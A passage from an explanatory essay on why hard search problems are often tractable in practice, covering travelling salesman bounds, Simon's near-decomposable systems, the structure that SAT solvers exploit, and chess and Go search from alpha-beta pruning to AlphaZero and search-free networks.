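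Their algorithm relies on the fact that it is faster to find out whether the number of round trips is odd or even than whether there are any. An odd number can't be zero, but an even one may be. So the algorithm randomly deletes some roads, duplicates others and gives the copies random weights. If a round trip exists, there is a chance of around (49/50)^n that the number of trips with some particular total weight is odd. Each attempt takes about (15/8)^n steps, and about (50/49)^n attempts are enough, so the total is

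(15/8)^n · (50/49)^n ≈ 1.913^n.

With a fixed computing budget, this lower base allows about 7 percent more cities than a base of 2. The improvement took 64 years, during which the practical record grew by a factor of more than 1,700. It doesn't yet apply to finding the shortest trip. *Exact Capacitated Vehicle Routing in Base-Two Exponential Time* (2026) still lists a base below 2 as an open problem when the roads have arbitrary lengths.

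### Instances that defeat the solver

The larger records all come from maps or circuit layouts, where most good links join near neighbours. A table of arbitrary distances may lack this structure. But a problem drawn from a map is not necessarily easy either, as Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) showed in November in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*.

Vercesi and Buchanan looked for instances that need very many subtour rules, which keep a tour in one piece. If a solver leaves out too many of these rules, its best solution is a set of separate loops with a shorter total length than any real tour. When the distance from A to B may differ from the distance back, the number of rules needed for n cities grows, in the worst case, at least in proportion to 1.618^n. When distances are the same in both directions and no detour is shorter than the direct route,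 it still grows at least as fast as 1.272^n. They also constructed instances in the plane, with straight-line distances, that need exponentially many rules.

Concorde's running time on these instances grows exponentially, even though the relaxation with all the subtour rules gives a lower bound very close to the length of the best tour. So a small gap between the two does not ensure a quick proof. The 2^(c·√n) guarantee covers the instances with straight-line distances, so their difficulty for Concorde comes from its method rather than from the problem itself. A company planning deliveries is unlikely to encounter such an instance by accident, but someone could build one deliberately to stop a solver.

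### Tours that are nearly optimal

Lower bounds are also useful for problems too large to solve exactly, because they limit how far the best known tour can be from the optimum. One such problem, the World Tour, has 1.9 million cities. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, updated in October 2025, Helsgaun's best tour is at most 0.0471 percent longer than the shortest possible one, which would be less than 5 kilometres on a route of 10,000 kilometres. Another team's record tour from June 2003 was about 0.083 percent longer than the same lower bound. Further work can shorten the current best tour by at most 0.047 percent, and perhaps much less, since the shortest possible tour may be longer than the lower bound, which dates from 2007.

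Researchers can compute lower bounds for still larger problems. Cook's group is preparing to apply the method to a tour of 1.33 billion stars. In a smaller trial run, according to the University of Waterloo, the researchers used 288 processor cores to search overlapping regions of space in parallel for cutting planes, which they combined into one huge linear program. They solved this program only approximately, then adjusted the result to get a valid bound, showing that no tour of the trial set is shorter than 194,297,429.7 parsecs.

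An optimal tour can also be found years before anyone proves that it is optimal. For the circuit problem with 8,197 points, LKH found a tour of length 22,339 in June 2002, and Hung Dinh Nguyen found one of length 22,338 in February 2003. Concorde proved in April 2017 that 22,338 is the minimum. An engineer who needed the route in 2003 would not have got a shorter one by waiting fourteen years for the proof, and even the 2002 tour was less than 0.005 percent longer than the minimum.

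## Problems that split into nearly separate parts

Many problems, like travelling salesman problems drawn from maps, consist of parts that barely affect one another. A solver that can solve each part separately adds up the possibilities instead of multiplying them, so search time no longer grows exponentially with the size of the whole problem.

### Safes and watches

The social scientist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagines a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief has to try half of the 10^20 combinations on average, which would take 1.6 trillion years at one per second. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries for each. That takes about 500 tries, or a little over eight minutes.

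An eleventh dial multiplies the work on the silent safe by 100, but adds only 50 tries for the clicking one. With twice the time, a thief can open a clicking safe with twice as many dials, or a silent one with 0.15 of a dial more. (A good cipher is a safe that never clicks.)

Simon's parable of two watchmakers is about building rather than searching. Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable unit, ten units into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch. Each watch takes him 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, and an interruption ruins only the assembly he is working on.

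Suppose the phone rings with probability 0.01 while either man is adding a piece. Tempus then completes an attempt with probability 0.99^1000, or about 43 times in a million, while Hora completes an assembly with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.90. To add n pieces in a row without an interruption, a watchmaker has to add

(1/0.99^n − 1)/0.01

pieces on average, counting the wasted ones. That is 2.3 million for one of Tempus's watches. For Hora it is 10.6 per assembly, or about 1,170 per watch, so Tempus takes some 2,000 times as long. Simon's own rough estimate is 4,000, because he charges Hora five pieces per attempt, although most of Hora's attempts run to the full ten.

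For Tempus, each extra part multiplies the work by about 1/0.99, or 1.01. If he doubles his working time, his watches can have 69 more parts, whereas Hora's can have twice as many parts as before. Simon thinks problem solving works much the same way. A partial result that the solver can recognise as progress is like one of Hora's stable units, because later failures don't undo it.

### Near-decomposability and treewidth

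Few real systems split into parts as separate as the dials of a safe. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are "weak, but not negligible". Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through aggregates, such as their averages.

Herbert Simon's "The Architecture of Complexity" gives the example of a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms are well insulated, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the temperature within each room is almost uniform, though the rooms still differ from one another. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. To predict this slower change, an engineer needs only one thermometer per room.

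Puzzles with switches and rules have an exact counterpart. Suppose a row has 1,000 switches, and every rule mentions only switches at most ten places apart. A solver can work along the row, keeping a table of the 1,024 possible settings of the last ten switches. For each setting, the table records whether some setting of all the earlier switches obeys every rule so far. To add the next switch, the solver tries it on and off with each entry, strikes out whatever breaks a rule, and drops the oldest switch from the table. That takes about 2,000 checks per switch, or two million in total. Brute-force search would have to go through 2^1000 settings, or about 10^301.

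Treewidth extends this idea from rows to branching arrangements. Roughly, a puzzle has treewidth w if a solver can cut it into small pieces and never has to remember more than about w switches at any cut. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, state the classical result: given a suitable division, the time is exponential in the treewidth but linear in the size of the formula. It is close to

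2^w · n.

For n = 1,000 and w = 10, this is about a million steps, which matches the two million checks up to a constant factor. Doubling n doubles the work, while raising w from 10 to 20 multiplies it by 1,024. A solver that can take 2^60 steps could handle 1,000 switches with a treewidth of up to 50, and one with a million times more computing power could reach about 70. The work still grows exponentially, but with the treewidth instead of the number of switches.

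### Solvers that learn from conflicts

Engineers use satisfiability solvers to check chips and programs. They write a logical formula whose solutions would be errors, such as inputs that put a chip into a forbidden state within 100 clock cycles. If the formula has no solution, the chip has no such error. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung et al., 2021) reports that solvers easily handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables and clauses, far more than the worst-case guarantees cover.

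Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, describe as an extension of an older backtracking method. The older method sets switches one at a time. When only one unset switch can still satisfy a rule, the method sets that switch to satisfy it, and when a rule breaks, the method goes back and tries something else. A clause-learning solver also identifies which earlier choices caused the conflict and adds a rule forbidding that combination.

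Suppose a solver has turned switch 1 on, has made choices about switches 2 to 50, and now turns on switch 51. The puzzle includes these rules:

- switch 1 is off, or 51 is off, or 52 is on;
- switch 1 is off, or 52 is off, or 53 is on;
- switch 51 is off, or 52 is off, or 53 is off.

With switches 1 and 51 on, the top rule forces switch 52 on, and the middle rule then forces switch 53 on, which breaks the bottom rule. This conflict doesn't depend on switches 2 to 50. The solver therefore adds the rule "switch 1 is off, or switch 51 is off", which excludes a quarter of all settings. Without this rule, the solver might run into the same conflict again for each of the 2^49 settings of switches 2 to 50.

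### New solvers on old machines

Faster computers have helped satisfiability solvers too. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tried to separate the progress due to hardware from the progress due to better solvers. They ran old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019, allowing 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas. The table shows how many formulas each solver finished.

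| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| At least one of these three | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one of these three | 124 | 198 |

Together, the new solvers on the old computer solved 124 formulas, as did the old solvers on the new computer. Individually, the new solvers did a little better, averaging 94 formulas to the old solvers' 80. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware.

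The two kinds of progress also reinforced each other. On average, the 2019 computer let an old solver finish 27 more formulas and a new solver 97 more. We would expect this if the new solvers have a smaller growth factor. But Fichte and colleagues suspect that part of the difference comes from programmers tuning the new solvers to modern processors.

All six solvers learn clauses, so the contest doesn't measure the gain from clause learning itself. For comparison, the team also ran programs that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style. On the 2019 computer, his backtracking solver finished 4 formulas and his clause-learning solver finished 98. When another program simplified the formulas first, they finished 45 and 104.

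### What makes a formula easy

Researchers have looked for more than twenty years for the structure that clause learning exploits. In *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*, Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003) proposed that a few switches often control the rest. They call a set of switches a backdoor if a fast procedure can solve the rest of the problem once those switches are set correctly. A logistics puzzle with 6,783 switches had a backdoor of only 12, which have 4,096 possible combinations of settings. In all five of their examples, the backdoor contained at most about 1 percent of the switches.

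A solver still has to find the backdoor, and there are about 2 × 10^37 ways to choose 12 switches out of 6,783. Williams and colleagues therefore assume that the solver has a good rule of thumb for choosing switches. Under that assumption, a small enough backdoor makes the running time polynomial. They also measured only puzzles that have solutions, and checking a correct chip produces a puzzle with no solution.

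In *Impact of Community Structure on SAT Solver Performance* (2014), Newsham, Ganesh and colleagues looked instead at communities, groups of variables that share many clauses with each other and few with the rest. The usual measure is modularity, which is close to 1 when the communities are easy to separate. On about 800 formulas from a solver competition, the numbers of variables and clauses accounted for 31 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the solving time. Adding the number of communities and the modularity raised this to 52 percent. The team also found a possible reason. Solvers learn thousands of clauses a second and have to delete many of them, and the ones they rate as most useful tend to involve few communities.

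Later evidence was weaker. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues, 2017) tested several measures on about 7,000 formulas. Among formulas from applications, models using community measures accounted for 6 percent of the variation, models using treewidth for 5 percent, and models using backdoors for 4 to 14 percent. The 2014 sample mixed industrial, random and specially constructed formulas, so community measures may have done well there partly because they differ between these kinds of formula.

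Zulkoski and colleagues estimated that the treewidth of the application formulas averaged 32 percent of the number of variables. These are upper estimates, but the table method would be hopeless on a puzzle with 1,000 switches and a treewidth of 320, so solvers that finish such puzzles must be using something else.

A puzzle can have a large treewidth and still be easy. One example has 900 switches in a 30-by-30 grid, plus a master switch. The rules that link neighbours in a row apply only when the master switch is on, and the rules that link neighbours in a column apply only when it is off. The treewidth is about 30, so the table method needs around a trillion steps. But once the master switch is set, only separate rows or separate columns remain, and a few thousand steps are enough. *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time* (2026) gives a method that solves a class of formulas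 of this kind in time proportional to their length.

Li and colleagues improved on the community measures by looking for communities within communities. Their model accounted for 83 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the solving time across several kinds of formula, but only 48 percent for cryptographic ones. They also generated artificial formulas to test one property at a time. When they enlarged the smallest communities from 15 switches to 20, the solving time rose from 5 seconds to more than 5,000.

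Separating the parts of a puzzle helps only if each part is manageable. To show this, Mull and colleagues start with any hard puzzle, link all its switches with harmless extra rules, and make ten copies with separate switches. The result has a modularity of at least 0.9, but solving it still requires solving the original puzzle. They also proved that random formulas with high modularity but few communities take clause-learning solvers exponential time.

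Zhang and colleagues tested the remaining explanations in 2026 on 766 families of chip-checking formulas. Within a family, each formula covers one more clock cycle than the last, up to 100. The solving time grew linearly with the number of cycles in 333 families, polynomially but faster than linearly in 268, and exponentially in 148. The other 17 fitted no category. An engineer with twice the computing power could therefore check twice as many cycles of some chips, but only a fixed number of extra cycles of others.

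All these formulas are chains of clock cycles, and modularity is high in both the linear and the exponential families. A table method would take linear time for every family, though the table would have 2^200 entries if 200 switches connected one cycle to the next. So neither treewidth nor community structure distinguishes the easy families from the hard ones.

They did differ in how much information a solver has to carry from one part to the next. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that two versions of a circuit, one computing x + y and the other y + x, always give the same result. If 64 wires cross the middle of each, the 128 wires have 2^128 possible settings. But the solver may need to record only that each wire carries the same signal as its partner, a summary that takes 128 short rules. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) calls a sequence of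 such summaries a proofdoor. It proves that an idealised clause-learning solver can finish in polynomial time if the summaries are short and each depends on little of the one before.

Zhang and colleagues found that in the linear families, the solver usually built up short summaries from one chunk to the next. In the exponential families, the summaries they sampled grew exponentially. This finding is a correlation, from a solver with some standard features turned off, but it fits better than the earlier measures. It also resembles Simon's second condition, that the parts affect each other only in aggregate. Vijay Ganesh, who helped propose communities as an explanation in 2014, co-authored both this work and the 2017 tests.

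### Missing parts and bad divisions

Random formulas have no nearly separate parts to exploit. Their average modularity in the 2017 tests was 0.14, compared with 0.75 for formulas from applications. Li and colleagues found that in random formulas the number of links between the largest groups grows in proportion to the number of variables, while in formulas from hardware and software checking it grows more slowly.

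Many random formulas are provably hard for clause-learning solvers. When such a solver shows that a formula has no solution, the rules it has learned form a step-by-step proof. Mull and colleagues cite the theorem that random unsolvable formulas, over a certain range of rules per switch, almost always require exponentially long proofs of this type. For those formulas, a solver needs an exponentially long proof however cleverly it chooses which switch to set next.

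A solver that reasons differently can sometimes solve a high-treewidth formula quickly if the formula has another kind of structure. *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* (2024) tested formulas about whether an odd or even number of switches are on. The running time of CaDiCaL, a clause-learning solver, grew exponentially with treewidth. Another solver, which can also treat such conditions as a system of linear equations, solved every formula within a few seconds.

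Finding the parts can also be hard. Krone (2026), in *SAT-Driven Exact Treewidth via Safe Separators and Structure-Aware Encodings*, notes that computing treewidth exactly is NP-hard, and uses a satisfiability solver for the search. For the parity formulas, the researchers could compute the exact treewidth of only 30 graphs within a one-hour limit, although each had just 100 nodes. Singh and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a formula, divided in a given way, has a proofdoor of a given size.

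A solver doesn't need the best division, though, and many problems already come with a good one. Formulas for checking chips are divided into clock cycles, and a firm's accounts into departments. But a bad division can greatly increase the work. Singh and colleagues proved that, for some arithmetic circuits, cutting the formula one way makes the summaries exponentially long, while cutting it another way keeps them short.

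Weak links between parts may also add up. In Simon's building, someone who ignored the heat passing between rooms would predict the temperatures well for a few hours and badly after a few days. In an exact puzzle, even a single link can decide whether a solution exists, so the work depends on how many switches the parts share. If two groups of 50 switches share five more, a solver can try each of the 32 settings of those five and search the two groups separately, which takes about 2^56 steps instead of 2^105. Each additional shared switch doubles the work. Clause-learning solvers also add links of their own. According to *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016), the clauses they learn tend to break up the formula's original communities.

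### Whether the world is modular or only looks it

Simon argued that most complex systems are modular because non-modular ones would have taken too long to arise. As with Hora's watches, a complex organism can evolve much faster if its simpler components are already stable. Nobody has to plan this, since the stable combinations are the ones that last. Simon saw the same pattern in history, where Alexander the Great's empire broke up after his death into some of the major units he had assembled it from. Another reason social systems are modular is that a person can hold only one conversation at a time and so can work closely with only a few others.

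Simon admitted that the watchmaker model is unrealistic. He also suggested that complex systems without a modular structure could exist without our noticing or understanding them, because understanding them might take more memory and calculation than people have. He still thought that the evolutionary explanation was "at least half the truth".

For engineered systems, the formulas give some evidence that the parts are real. A program found the communities without anyone judging what belongs together, and it found far clearer ones in formulas from applications than in random formulas. Li and colleagues suggest that the formulas inherit this structure from the systems they describe, which people design in modules. But people also choose designs they can understand and test, so chips and programs are a biased sample of the problems a more capable solver might take on.

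If people have overlooked systems whose parts are too entangled for them to understand, a more powerful solver might understand some of these. How many it could understand depends on why they are difficult. If a system has short summaries that nobody has noticed, finding them could make it tractable at once. But if it has a large treewidth and no shorter summary, a million times more computing power lets the solver handle only about 20 more shared variables.

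## Chess and Go

A chess position rarely splits into nearly separate parts, because a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Each additional move multiplies the number of possible continuations by about 35. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who expected the hardest mathematical problems to keep people employed for similar reasons. The essay replies that chess and Go are hard in the same way, and that computers already beat people at both. They examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

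### Alpha-beta pruning

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. Its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those and so on form a game tree. Since the tree is far too large to follow to the end of the game, the program stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a quick estimate of how good a position is. A crude one counts the pieces, with a queen worth about nine pawns. (A move here means one player's turn, so a search eight moves deep covers four turns for each side.)

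Suppose you have three possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The table gives the value to you, in pawns, of each of the nine resulting positions.

| Your move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Worst for you |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −2 | (+4) | (+5) | −2 |
| C | 0 | (+6) | (−1) | −1 |

The opponent will pick whichever reply is worst for you, so A is your best move. Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same conclusion without evaluating the four positions in brackets. Checking every reply to A shows that you can get at least +1. The first reply to B leaves you with −2. The other two can't raise B above that, because the opponent can choose the first, so the program skips them. The first reply to C also leaves you with less than +1, so the program skips the rest.

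The order matters. If the program had started with the reply worth +5 to B, it would have had to go on looking. *Alpha-beta pruning*, a guide for chess programmers, gives the best case, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out in 1975. If every position has b moves and the program always looks at the best one first, a search to depth d evaluates

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the first exponent rounds d/2 up and the second rounds it down. For the small tree that is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For b = 35 and d = 8 it is about 3 million, where a full search would need 2.25 trillion. Without pruning, 3 million evaluations would be enough for only about four moves.

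Alpha-beta pruning halves the exponent when the best moves are searched first, because the program has to consider every choice for only one of the two players. It must check every reply to show that a move is good, but one good reply is enough to show that a move is bad. The growth factor falls from 35 to its square root, 5.9, so the program can search twice as deep with the same amount of computation. If the moves are searched in random order, the factor is roughly 14.

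A program can't identify the best move before searching, but it can estimate which moves are likely to be good. *Best-Case Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* suggests sorting the moves with the evaluation function, and notes that the usual performance is reasonably close to the best case. Programs also search to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and use each result to order the moves for the next search. With a growth factor of 5.9, all the shallower searches together take only a fifth as long as the last one. Because different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, programs also keep a table of positions they have already searched.

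### Cuts that can hide the best move

Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as a full search to the same depth, but strong programs also skip lines that only probably don't matter. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer chess championship, does this.

Null-move pruning is one technique for reducing the search. The program searches a position as if the player to move had passed, which the rules don't allow. If that player's position is still so good that the opponent would have avoided it, a real move would presumably make it even better, so the program stops searching there. This reasoning fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse and passing would be better. Stockfish therefore tries to detect positions where zugzwang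 is likely and doesn't use null-move pruning in them.

Late-move reductions save even more. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Late Move Reductions*, a program typically searches the first three or four moves on its list to full depth and most of the others less deeply. The engine Weiss reduces the depth for a quiet move, one that captures nothing and promotes no pawn, by

1.35 + ln(depth) · ln(move number) / 2.75.

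In a search to a depth of 20, the program searches the twentieth move on the list about 4.6 moves less deeply. If each move of depth doubles the work, this saves 96 percent of the work on that move. When the shallower search returns a surprisingly good score, the program searches the move again to full depth, so it misses only moves whose strength the shallower search doesn't reveal.

| Technique | What it skips | Safe or a bet |
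|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta pruning | replies to a move that one reply already refutes | safe |
| Endgame tables | the search itself, in positions with up to six or seven pieces | safe |
| Null-move pruning | positions that look good enough even after a pass | bet, fails in zugzwang |
| Futility pruning | moves that seem unable to raise the score enough | bet, fails if a move changes the score more than expected |
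| Late-move reductions | the last few moves of depth for low-ranked moves | bet, fails if a move pays off only later |

### The effective branching factor of Stockfish

*Useful data*, a page of measurements by the Stockfish project, reports how many positions each version searches from the start of the game. It defines the effective branching factor as the number b for which b^depth equals the number of positions searched.

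| Nominal depth | Stockfish 10 (2018) | Stockfish 14 (2021) | Stockfish 17 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.2 million | 2.1 million | 0.6 million |
| 30 | 135 million | 38 million | 6.3 million |
| 40 | 10 billion | 984 million | 41 million |
| 49 | 121 billion | 22 billion | 357 million |
| Effective branching factor at depth 49 | 1.68 | 1.63 | 1.49 |

A full search to depth 49 would need about 5 × 10^75 positions. Alpha-beta pruning would cut that to about 4 × 10^38 in the best case. Stockfish cuts it by a further factor of 10^30, mostly by betting on which lines it can abandon. The depth is nominal, because Stockfish abandons most lines long before the 49th move and follows only a few that far or further.

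At b = 1.49, doubling the computing power adds 1.7 moves of nominal depth, compared with 0.2 for a full search. The growth factor also falls as the search deepens, and between depths 30 and 49 each further move multiplied the work of version 17 by only about 1.24. Much older programs already had branching factors far below 35. Laskos, in *Branching Factor of top engines*, quotes a test on 24 positions in which Stockfish 3 searched between 1.5 and 1.8 times as many positions for each extra move. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, strong programs generally have branching factors near or below 2.

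A low branching factor doesn't prove that a program plays well. A program that followed a single random line would have a branching factor of 1 but would play badly. To find out whether searching fewer moves improves play, programmers have to run different versions of the program against one another.

### Elo ratings and time handicaps

Players and programmers measure strength on the Elo scale. If player A has a rating of R_A and player B a rating of R_B, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

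E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64 percent, a lead of 200 means 76 percent, and a lead of 400 means 91 percent. The ratio of the two players' expected scores is 10^(gap/400), so a given gap means the same ratio anywhere on the scale. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the best version of Stockfish in July 2021 a rating of 3547. That is 665 points above the highest rating any person has had, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. With that gap, Carlsen's expected score would be 2 percent. The comparison is loose, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

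The measured rating gap between two chess programs depends partly on the openings they play from. In the Stockfish project's tests with one minute per player plus 0.6 seconds a move, version 17 led version 14 by 164 points when the games started from deliberately unbalanced openings. The lead was only 72 points from more ordinary openings, where far more games ended in draws.

A time handicap avoids this problem to some extent. In games with ten seconds per player plus a tenth of a second a move, version 14 needed about six times as long to play as well as version 17. With eight times as long, it was 18 points ahead in the unbalanced openings. But when the starting time was a minute instead of ten seconds, version 14 was still 46 points behind with eight times as long. The project estimates that it would need about 16 times as long to draw level, but this is an extrapolation, since the published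 matches stop at eight times. Version 17's advantage grows with the time available, as we would expect if it has a smaller growth factor.

New programs also do well on very old computers. IBM's Deep Blue used 480 specialised processors to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern program would have reached Kasparov's level on a single 100-megahertz 486, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994, three years before the match.

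Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the variation in chess programs' ratings since 1957 to computing power. They found that ratings rose 242 points with each tenfold increase. But computers and programs both improved steadily over those decades, so a statistical model that includes only computing power will attribute to it much of the gain from better programs.

### Why pruning was not enough for Go

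In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and score by surrounding territory. After one move each, a chess game can be in 400 different positions and a Go game in about 130,000. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. At its best, alpha-beta pruning would reduce that number to about 16, which is nearly three times the corresponding figure for chess.

The lack of a good evaluation function was a worse problem for Go programs. In chess, a player who is a queen ahead usually wins, and a program can count queens quickly. In Go, all stones are alike. The result depends on which groups of stones will survive, and that may not become clear for another hundred moves. A program that stopped searching after six or eight moves could not reliably compare the positions it had reached. It also had no good way to decide which moves to examine first, and alpha-beta pruning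 saves little without good move ordering. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

AlphaGo used neural networks to reduce the search. A policy network assigns each legal move a probability of being a good choice, so the program can consider fewer moves at each step. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program can stop following a line before the outcome is clear. A program that looks eight moves ahead has about 390,000 lines to examine if it considers only the five most promising moves at each step, compared with 1.5 × 10^19 if it considers all 250 legal moves.

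AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, has one network with both outputs. It doesn't fix the number of moves to consider. Its search, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, builds up a tree by repeating four steps:

1. Start from the current position and follow the tree, choosing at each step a move that has a high probability, good results so far, or few visits.
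2. On reaching a position outside the tree, add it.
3. Ask the network for the value of the new position and the probabilities of the moves from it.
4. Update the average value of every move along the path.

When time runs out, the program plays the move it has visited most often. Programs of this type usually choose which move to follow by adding to its average value a bonus proportional to

P · √N / (1 + n),

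where P is the probability from the policy network, N the number of visits to the position, and n the number of visits to the move. Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times. A move with a probability of 0.5 and 60 visits gets a bonus of 0.08, and an untried move with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.01. Unless the favourites turn out badly, the program leaves the unlikely move alone for a long time. This is a bet too, and a move the network wrongly considers hopeless may never get a visit.

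Monte Carlo search is also less affected by the network's mistakes. Alpha-beta search passes the value of a single final position up the tree, so one serious overestimate can decide the move. Monte Carlo search averages over many positions, which tends to cancel such errors out. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is why AlphaZero could use a network that sometimes misjudges positions.

### Positions per second

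In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish at one minute per move. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

| Program | Positions per second | Evaluation function |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | 200 million | written by people |
| Stockfish 8 (2017) | 70 million | written by people |
| AlphaZero (2017) | 80,000 | large neural network |

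AlphaZero examined fewer than 1/800 as many positions as Stockfish, but it didn't necessarily use less computing power, because its network does far more arithmetic per position and ran on four of Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks. The conditions may also have favoured AlphaZero. Stockfish had only one gigabyte for its table of searched positions, and the Stockfish project later tested a newer version and found that an overfull table can lower its rating by as much as 95 Elo points. In a 1,000-game rematch that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, a lead of about 50 Elo points.

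Stockfish has since adopted learned evaluation too. Version 12, from 2020, introduced a small neural network that recalculates only what a move has changed. Version 12 was between 174 and 217 points stronger than version 11, depending on the openings, by far the largest improvement between successive versions from 7 to 15. But its effective branching factor hardly changed. It searched 21 billion positions to reach depth 49, compared with 24 billion for the last version without the network. The branching factor doesn't measure the improvement because the better evaluation made Stockfish stronger at the same depth.

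The network also reduced the need for exact calculation. Endgame tables for positions with up to six pieces used to add about 16 points to Stockfish's rating. By version 15 they added less than 3, presumably because the program already played most of those endings correctly.

Stockfish, the strongest chess program in 2026, still uses alpha-beta search but combines it with a neural network. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The announcement of Stockfish 19 reports a further gain of up to 44 points over version 18. Its developers trained the new network on hundreds of billions of positions evaluated by a Leela network.

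### Playing without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested whether a chess program could replace search with a network trained to estimate its result. They used Stockfish 16 to label positions and moves from 10 million games, producing 15 billion examples, and trained networks with up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluations. To choose a move, the program estimates the value of each legal move and plays the best, without considering any replies.

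The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that its rating in a tournament of chess programs was only 2299. The paper avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and because nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

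The strongest network of this kind in 2026 was Chessformer, which the Leela project trained to imitate the results of its own Monte Carlo search. Miłosz and colleagues then had it play against itself without any search and learn from the outcomes. This raised its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, and on positions with a forced checkmate in four from 77 to 81 percent. Training it on puzzles alone improved its puzzle accuracy but lowered its rating by about 260 points, so skill at puzzles is a poor measure of playing strength.

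Even after the extra training, Chessformer, which picks its moves without searching, still misses about one in five checkmates in four. Such a checkmate takes seven moves, counting both sides. With the moves in the best order, alpha-beta pruning needs to examine about 1.5 million positions to settle it for certain, which takes a second or two on an ordinary desktop computer. In 71 percent of the puzzles that the original network failed, the correct move was its second choice, so even a brief search of its top two moves might have been enough.

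Miłosz and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a smaller Leela network, which often identified the winning move in its middle layers and then replaced it with a safer one in its final layers. The network had learned to prefer safer moves, which is sensible in most positions but was a mistake in these.

### Whether training only moves the cost

Someone who accepts the argument from exponential cost might object that learned evaluation only moves the computation for search into training. AlphaZero's training did take a lot of computation. In nine hours on 5,000 TPUs, the program played 44 million games of chess against itself, running 800 simulations for every move. In each round, the search improved on the network's predictions, and the network then learned to predict the search's results, so the next search started from better predictions.

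If the training games lasted about 90 moves, training took some 3 × 10^12 evaluations, only slightly more than the 2.25 × 10^12 positions in a full search eight moves deep from one position. A full search 20 moves deep would take about 10^31, so training can't have come close to the exhaustive search it replaces. It worked because chess positions resemble one another, and what the network learns from one rook ending is useful in others. This kind of learning wouldn't help against a good cipher, because breaking one key doesn't help break the next.

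A network also has to be trained only once. AlphaZero's training took about as much work as searching 80,000 positions a second for 670,000 one-minute moves, or 15,000 games. Training therefore accounts for half of the total work after 15,000 games, and less than 2 percent after a million.

Training and search can replace each other at a fairly steady rate. In 2021 Andy Jones trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board of any size. He found that a program with ten times as much training needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. This held until the program was evaluating only a single position.

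Jones also found some support for the objection. On boards up to 9 by 9, each additional row and column multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by about seven. If that continued, a 19-by-19 board would need almost 300 million times as much as a 9-by-9 one. The computing power needed grows as 7^√n, where n is the number of cells, which is the same subexponential form as the running time of the travelling salesman program Concorde.

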